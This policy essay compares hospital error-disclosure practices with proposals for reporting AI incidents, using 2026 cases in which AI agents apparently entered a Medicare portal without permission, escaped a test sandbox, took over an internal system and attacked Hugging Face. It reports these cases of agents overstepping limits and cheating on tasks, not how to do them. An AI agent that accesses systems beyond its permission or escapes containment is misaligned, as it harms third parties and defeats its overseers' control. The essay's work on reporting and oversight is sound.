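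Zaheed Kara notes in a brief for GovAI that the public heard about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and breached companies, as well as from AI firms. But a victim that notices an intrusion may not know whom to ask about it, whereas a patient's family usually knows which hospital treated the patient. When Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, it wrote that the model behind the agent was "still not known", Scientific American reported. Kara therefore wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.

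England's experience also shows that a duty can fail because of its wording. If developers had to tell victims only about serious harm, they could argue about what counts as serious, as hospital staff do about moderate harm. A better rule would require notice whenever an agent has entered a non-public part of someone's system without permission. The developer can usually tell from the logs whether that happened, but often can't judge the harm. Some cases would remain doubtful, such as a portal whose code seems to offer visitors access, but the developer could describe the doubt in its notice.

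Some evidence suggests that companies respond both to a legal duty to disclose and to loopholes in it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. They cite a study which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Complaints measure honesty only indirectly, but these figures concern companies deciding whether to admit something, so they are closer to the AI case than a survey of doctors is.

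### Searching the logs

Record searches find unreported harm in hospitals because staff keep a chart whether or not they report an error, and because outsiders can read it. AI developers meet the first condition better than hospitals do. A nurse can leave the wrong dose out of the chart, but software normally records an agent's commands automatically. Other software can read those records in quantities that no hospital reviewer could manage. When Anthropic and OpenAI searched their records in the summer of 2026, they found intrusions that they had missed at the time and that some victims had never noticed.

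The second condition is mostly missing. Mrs. Jones can ask for her mother's chart, but Services Australia has no comparable right to OpenAI's logs. The agency's own records may show that something entered the portal, but not who sent it or why. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer, while the American state laws depend largely on what developers choose to look for.

Outsiders would also have to search many more records than hospital reviewers do. The federal hospital reviews could work with about 770 patients because roughly a quarter of them had suffered harm. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about one for every 47,000. If each intrusion took place in a single run, a random sample of 770 runs would have had less than a 2 percent chance of including even one. An auditor would need to run automatic triggers over all the records, checking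 for signs such as a password that nobody had given the agent, and then read the flagged runs. Hospital trigger tools use the same method on a sample of records.

An outside search also depends on which records survive. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they fear it will be used against them in court. Kara's brief recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, a stricter duty to disclose could lead a cautious legal department to have logs deleted sooner.

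A duty to disclose can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned that developers might test their models less rigorously if they had to reveal the results. The same incentive applies to searching old logs, because the company that searches most thoroughly will have the most to disclose. Regulators should therefore require developers to search for incidents as well as report them. Otherwise they would be relying on developers to search voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 after an attack had already become public.

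### Apology with payment

Patients were already bringing expensive lawsuits against the hospitals in Michigan and Massachusetts, and an apology and an early offer might reduce that expense. Few AI developers face such lawsuits from the victims of their agents. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion won't sue over it, and one that does know may have lost little except staff time. Studdert and colleagues' prediction that disclosure would create lawsuits may therefore fit AI better than medicine.

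Parts of the hospital programmes would still be useful. Hospital staff in Massachusetts speak to the family before the investigation and decide about fault afterwards. A developer could do the same, and give the victim a named person to call. It could also offer practical help, such as paying for the victim's own investigation and repairs. A small charity with one part-time web administrator might value that more than an apology.

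*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts the ways of dealing with harm by AI agents into three groups. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits, and the net is compensation without proof of fault. The net would help victims because they would struggle to prove what an agent did when the developer holds the logs. However, they would still need to know about an intrusion before they could claim compensation.

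### Confidential reports and safe harbours

Reformers who want confidential reporting often point to aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports from pilots and other staff since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, has NASA run the system, and NASA can't punish the people who report. NASA removes identifying details, and those who report are usually protected from penalties such as the suspension of a flying certificate. Patient safety organisations similarly offer hospitals protection in return for candour.

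A government could easily have incident reports sent to a body with no power to punish AI developers, but it would be harder to hide who had sent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. An anonymous report of an insulin overdose could have come from any of thousands of American hospitals, but a report of AI agents posting for two months on an abandoned German wiki would soon be traced to its developer. Kolt and colleagues noted that readers might identify a developer just from the tests it described. They thought anonymity made more sense for reports that developers share with one another than for reports to government.

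A safe harbour, which protects those who report early and candidly from some penalties, also depends on people fearing those penalties. Pilots fear losing their certificates because they need them to work. An American developer that kept quiet about an intrusion like the one in Australia would probably not break any of the state AI laws, so a promise not to punish it under those laws would be worth little. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to file reports if lawyers couldn't obtain them, but those doctors already feared lawsuits. Developers may be more afraid of bad publicity, which legislatures can't prevent.

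Lawmakers therefore need to create a real penalty for silence before they can offer to reduce it for developers that come forward. The Institute for Security and Technology describes liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop of the federal framework it assesses. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. It would be sensible to require that the developer has also told the victim. Otherwise it could qualify by reporting confidentially to the regulator, and the website's owner would know no more than Mrs. Jones does when a hospital reports only to its patient safety organisation.

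A system borrowed from another industry can do badly, as one did on American railways. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model, and NASA ran both systems, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought the system ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. The developers compete fiercely, have almost no unions to help run such a programme, and might gain too much influence over a regulator that depended on their goodwill.

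Developers already share some information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and reports that the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements. The exchange may well help one company avoid another's mistakes, but it was not designed to tell a government agency that an AI agent has been inside the agency's portal.

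Confidentiality could help employees more than it helps companies. Most people who report to NASA do so as individuals, and an AI engineer who disagreed with a decision to stay silent might also want to tell someone outside the company. But if only four people had investigated the intrusion, the company could probably guess which of them had reported it. The engineer would need legal protection from retaliation as well as a confidential place to report.

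### Just culture when a company decides

A just culture helps when staff are afraid to report, but there is little sign that such fear delayed notice of the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it. The case resembles one in which hospital staff have filed an incident report but the hospital has not yet told the patient.

Training in how to break bad news and support from colleagues can help a frightened nurse admit a mistake, but they would do little to change a company's decision to delay disclosure, which passes through lawyers and executives. That decision does leave emails and meeting notes, so a regulator could find out who wanted to wait and why. England's duty of candour applied to hospitals as organisations, which left individual managers with little to lose. A law for AI developers could avoid that weakness by making a named executive responsible for telling victims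 on time.

The principle behind a just culture can still guide how regulators treat companies. A regulator could be lenient about an unintended intrusion but severe about hiding it, as Bosk's senior surgeons were with their trainees. This would also partly address the fear that honesty only invites punishment.

Leniency needs limits, or it would protect careless testing. OpenAI resumed testing in early July, two days after its responders found that agents had taken over an internal system, and the attack on Hugging Face soon followed. Under David Marx's scheme for hospitals, the response would depend on whether staff had misjudged the danger or knowingly ignored it. OpenAI's own account suggests that they misjudged it, but a regulator would need an independent investigation to check this.

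### Independent investigation

England's health investigators can examine a hospital without its permission, but the outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack needed permission from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* describes a separate review that OpenAI was running itself, with outside advisers. Such reviews can be honest and useful, but a developer with something to hide could decline to hold one.

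Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that a voluntary system puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that refuses. They want authorities to have investigative powers, partly because nobody can know in advance which details will matter. They would ask how hard it was to escape the sandbox in the Hugging Face attack, whether the task had pushed the agents towards cheating, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before.

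This remedy may work better in AI than in medicine. England's investigators can take only a tiny share of the incidents across hundreds of hospitals. An AI investigator would have a handful of large developers to watch, and a flaw in one company's test environment may well exist at another's. But the investigator would have difficulty hiring experts. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone was investing $4 billion in Anthropic. An agency that can't afford people who understand the logs would have to depend on the company to explain them.

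### The Medicare intrusion with each remedy in place

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June 2026, and OpenAI told Services Australia 83 days later. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the entry for the first 54 days. The company then knew for 29 days before it told the agency. The table gives estimates of what each remedy could have changed if everything else had stayed the same.

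| Remedy | Likely effect | Notice to Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | – | 10 September |
| Duty to notify within 72 hours of discovery | Cuts the 29 days to three | 15 August |
| The same duty, with a weekly search of logs | Could also cut the 54 days to about seven | About 29 June |
| Apology with payment | A named contact and help with repairs | 10 September |
| Confidential report to a government body | Helps only if that body may warn victims | Mid-August at best |
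| Just culture for staff | Little, since staff had recorded the intrusion | 10 September |
| Independent investigation | Explains the delay afterwards | 10 September |

The 72-hour duty would have brought notice 26 days earlier, but only if its threshold covered the intrusion. The thresholds in the American state laws would not cover it. No reporting duty would have shortened the first eight weeks, because the company had not yet found the intrusion.

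The estimate for weekly searches is optimistic because it assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the intrusion the first time it looked. Anthropic's first search missed an intrusion from January, and OpenAI had billions of runs to review. Still, searching new runs as they finish should be easier than reconstructing months of them later, and even a search that took until the middle of July would have saved more time than the reporting duty.

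A confidential report could have helped if the recipient had passed on a warning. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already issues similar warnings. In a pilot programme that began in 2022, it told more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, according to Gailmard and colleagues. A similar body could warn a website's owner without naming the developer, but the owner would then have trouble finding out what the agent had taken.

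Earlier notice would not have fixed the delays inside the Australian government. According to the timeline in Information Age, Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw after OpenAI's email arrived, and a weekend passed before staff began checking it. The 15th of August was a Saturday, so an email sent that day might also have waited until the following week. At the same pace, staff would have confirmed the flaw around 20 August instead of 15 September. An agreed emergency contact, like the one well-run hospital programmes provide for bereaved relatives, could have saved several more days.

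### What reformers have proposed

Researchers had drawn on medicine for AI reporting well before these incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, along with an independent agency to investigate the worst cases. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, put more weight on persuading developers to take part. Under their proposal, only companies that contributed safety information would receive it from others, and they might pay a deposit, refundable if they participated in good faith.

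Gailmard and colleagues, at Stanford University, compared 11 reporting systems and summarised 21 studies of such systems. Their medical examples come mainly from drugs and devices. The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to report serious problems, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. This part of medicine resembles AI development more closely than a hospital ward does, because drug companies, like AI developers, sell products that can harm strangers far from their offices. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers send about 90 percent of the reports in one of the agency's central databases. This suggests that a legal duty on companies can produce a steady flow of reports, though it doesn't show how many problems the manufacturers leave out.

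Gailmard and colleagues designed their system for AI models already in use, but the agents that entered the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face were still being trained or tested. Kara's brief, written after both events, covers models at those stages. The table lists its seven recommendations, each with the closest medical practice.

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest medical practice |
|---|---|
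| Require reports of near misses | Incident reports about errors that harmed nobody |
| Include training, testing and internal use | None; hospitals treat patients in the open |
| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | England's health safety investigators |
| Make agents easier to trace | None; patients know which hospital treated them |
| Specify which data developers must keep | The medical record |
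| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Just culture and legal privilege |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Changes made after a hospital investigation |

The last recommendation addresses a weakness that hospitals share, since many file reports and change nothing. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Under Kara's proposal, someone outside the company would check that those measures were in place.

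None of the seven proposals would require a developer to tell an organisation that an agent has entered its systems. They borrow mostly from medical reporting, which helps regulators and other hospitals learn, and much less from disclosure, which helps the person harmed. Arnold and Llerena come closer, since they want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and would ask how quickly OpenAI alerted those affected. A duty to tell the affected organisation directly would be simpler and faster, because the warning would not have to pass through a government office.

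Congress is also considering incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would combine incident reports with independent audits and emergency powers, and would override state law in three areas.

### Would regulators receive too many reports?

The reformers disagree most about near misses. Kara would make developers report them. The Frontier Model Forum would keep that reporting voluntary, because it fears that a broad duty to report would produce so many reports that officials would overlook the important ones. Gailmard and colleagues also want to start with a narrow list of severe events and extend it later, as the Food and Drug Administration did with one of its monitoring programmes.

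At one hospital that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none, so a system that collected only the worst events would miss most of what there is to learn. But someone has to read the reports of less serious events. OpenAI's agents carry out billions of runs, and a rule that required a report whenever an agent tried to access a restricted resource would produce too many reports to be useful.

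Voluntary reporting has a poor record, which counts against the Forum's answer. Hospital staff left most harm unreported, and most railway companies never joined their scheme. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the kind of warnings a regulator could miss. A report in May about agents reaching the internet might have led an outsider to ask whether the sandbox was secure, though it might also have gone unread.

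A compromise would require developers to report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission or escapes its containment environment, even if it does no harm. They could summarise lesser events every few months. The number of urgent reports should be manageable. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by October, after searching months of records, whereas Michigan's hospital risk managers received over 15,000 incident reports in one year.

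Officials would still have to be careful about comparing developers. Gailmard and colleagues point out that one can't infer much about risk from reports without also knowing how much people use each system. If one developer reports ten intrusions and another reports two, the first may have run ten times as many agents, or searched its logs more thoroughly. Publishing a ranking of developers by reported incidents would encourage them to search less.

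### Cost, haste and security

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports if they require a company to explain what went wrong before it knows. This is a fair warning about badly designed forms, but Wei and Heim suggest a first report soon after discovery and a fuller one later, and Arnold and Llerena would accept a bare notice while a company is still containing an incident. OpenAI's description of what its agent had taken from the Medicare portal changed after a four-week delay, so waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

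Searching for intrusions is expensive, but telling a victim about one costs very little. At more than $500,000 a day, OpenAI's review would cost over $180 million if it lasted a year. A small developer couldn't pay that, although it would also have fewer runs to search, and much of OpenAI's bill came from going back through old records. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that governments should share reports with people who can act on them, because by then most of the money has already been spent.

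Duplicate reporting rules are a more serious problem. Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents across 22 US federal agencies. A developer that had to send different forms to California, New York, Illinois and the EU within days of an attack might spend its best people's time on paperwork. A single form, sent to one office that passed it on to the regulators, would help. The US Coast Guard runs a centre like this for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies.

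Reports can also be dangerous. Kolt and colleagues warned that criminals might intercept them or that recipients might misuse them. An office holding descriptions of every unrepaired flaw AI agents had found would be an attractive target. A first notice to a regulator could therefore name the victim and the date but leave out how the agent got in. The victim needs that detail, preferably through a secure channel. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the portal's server would carry out instructions from anyone who sent them through its public interface, and it sent that email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.
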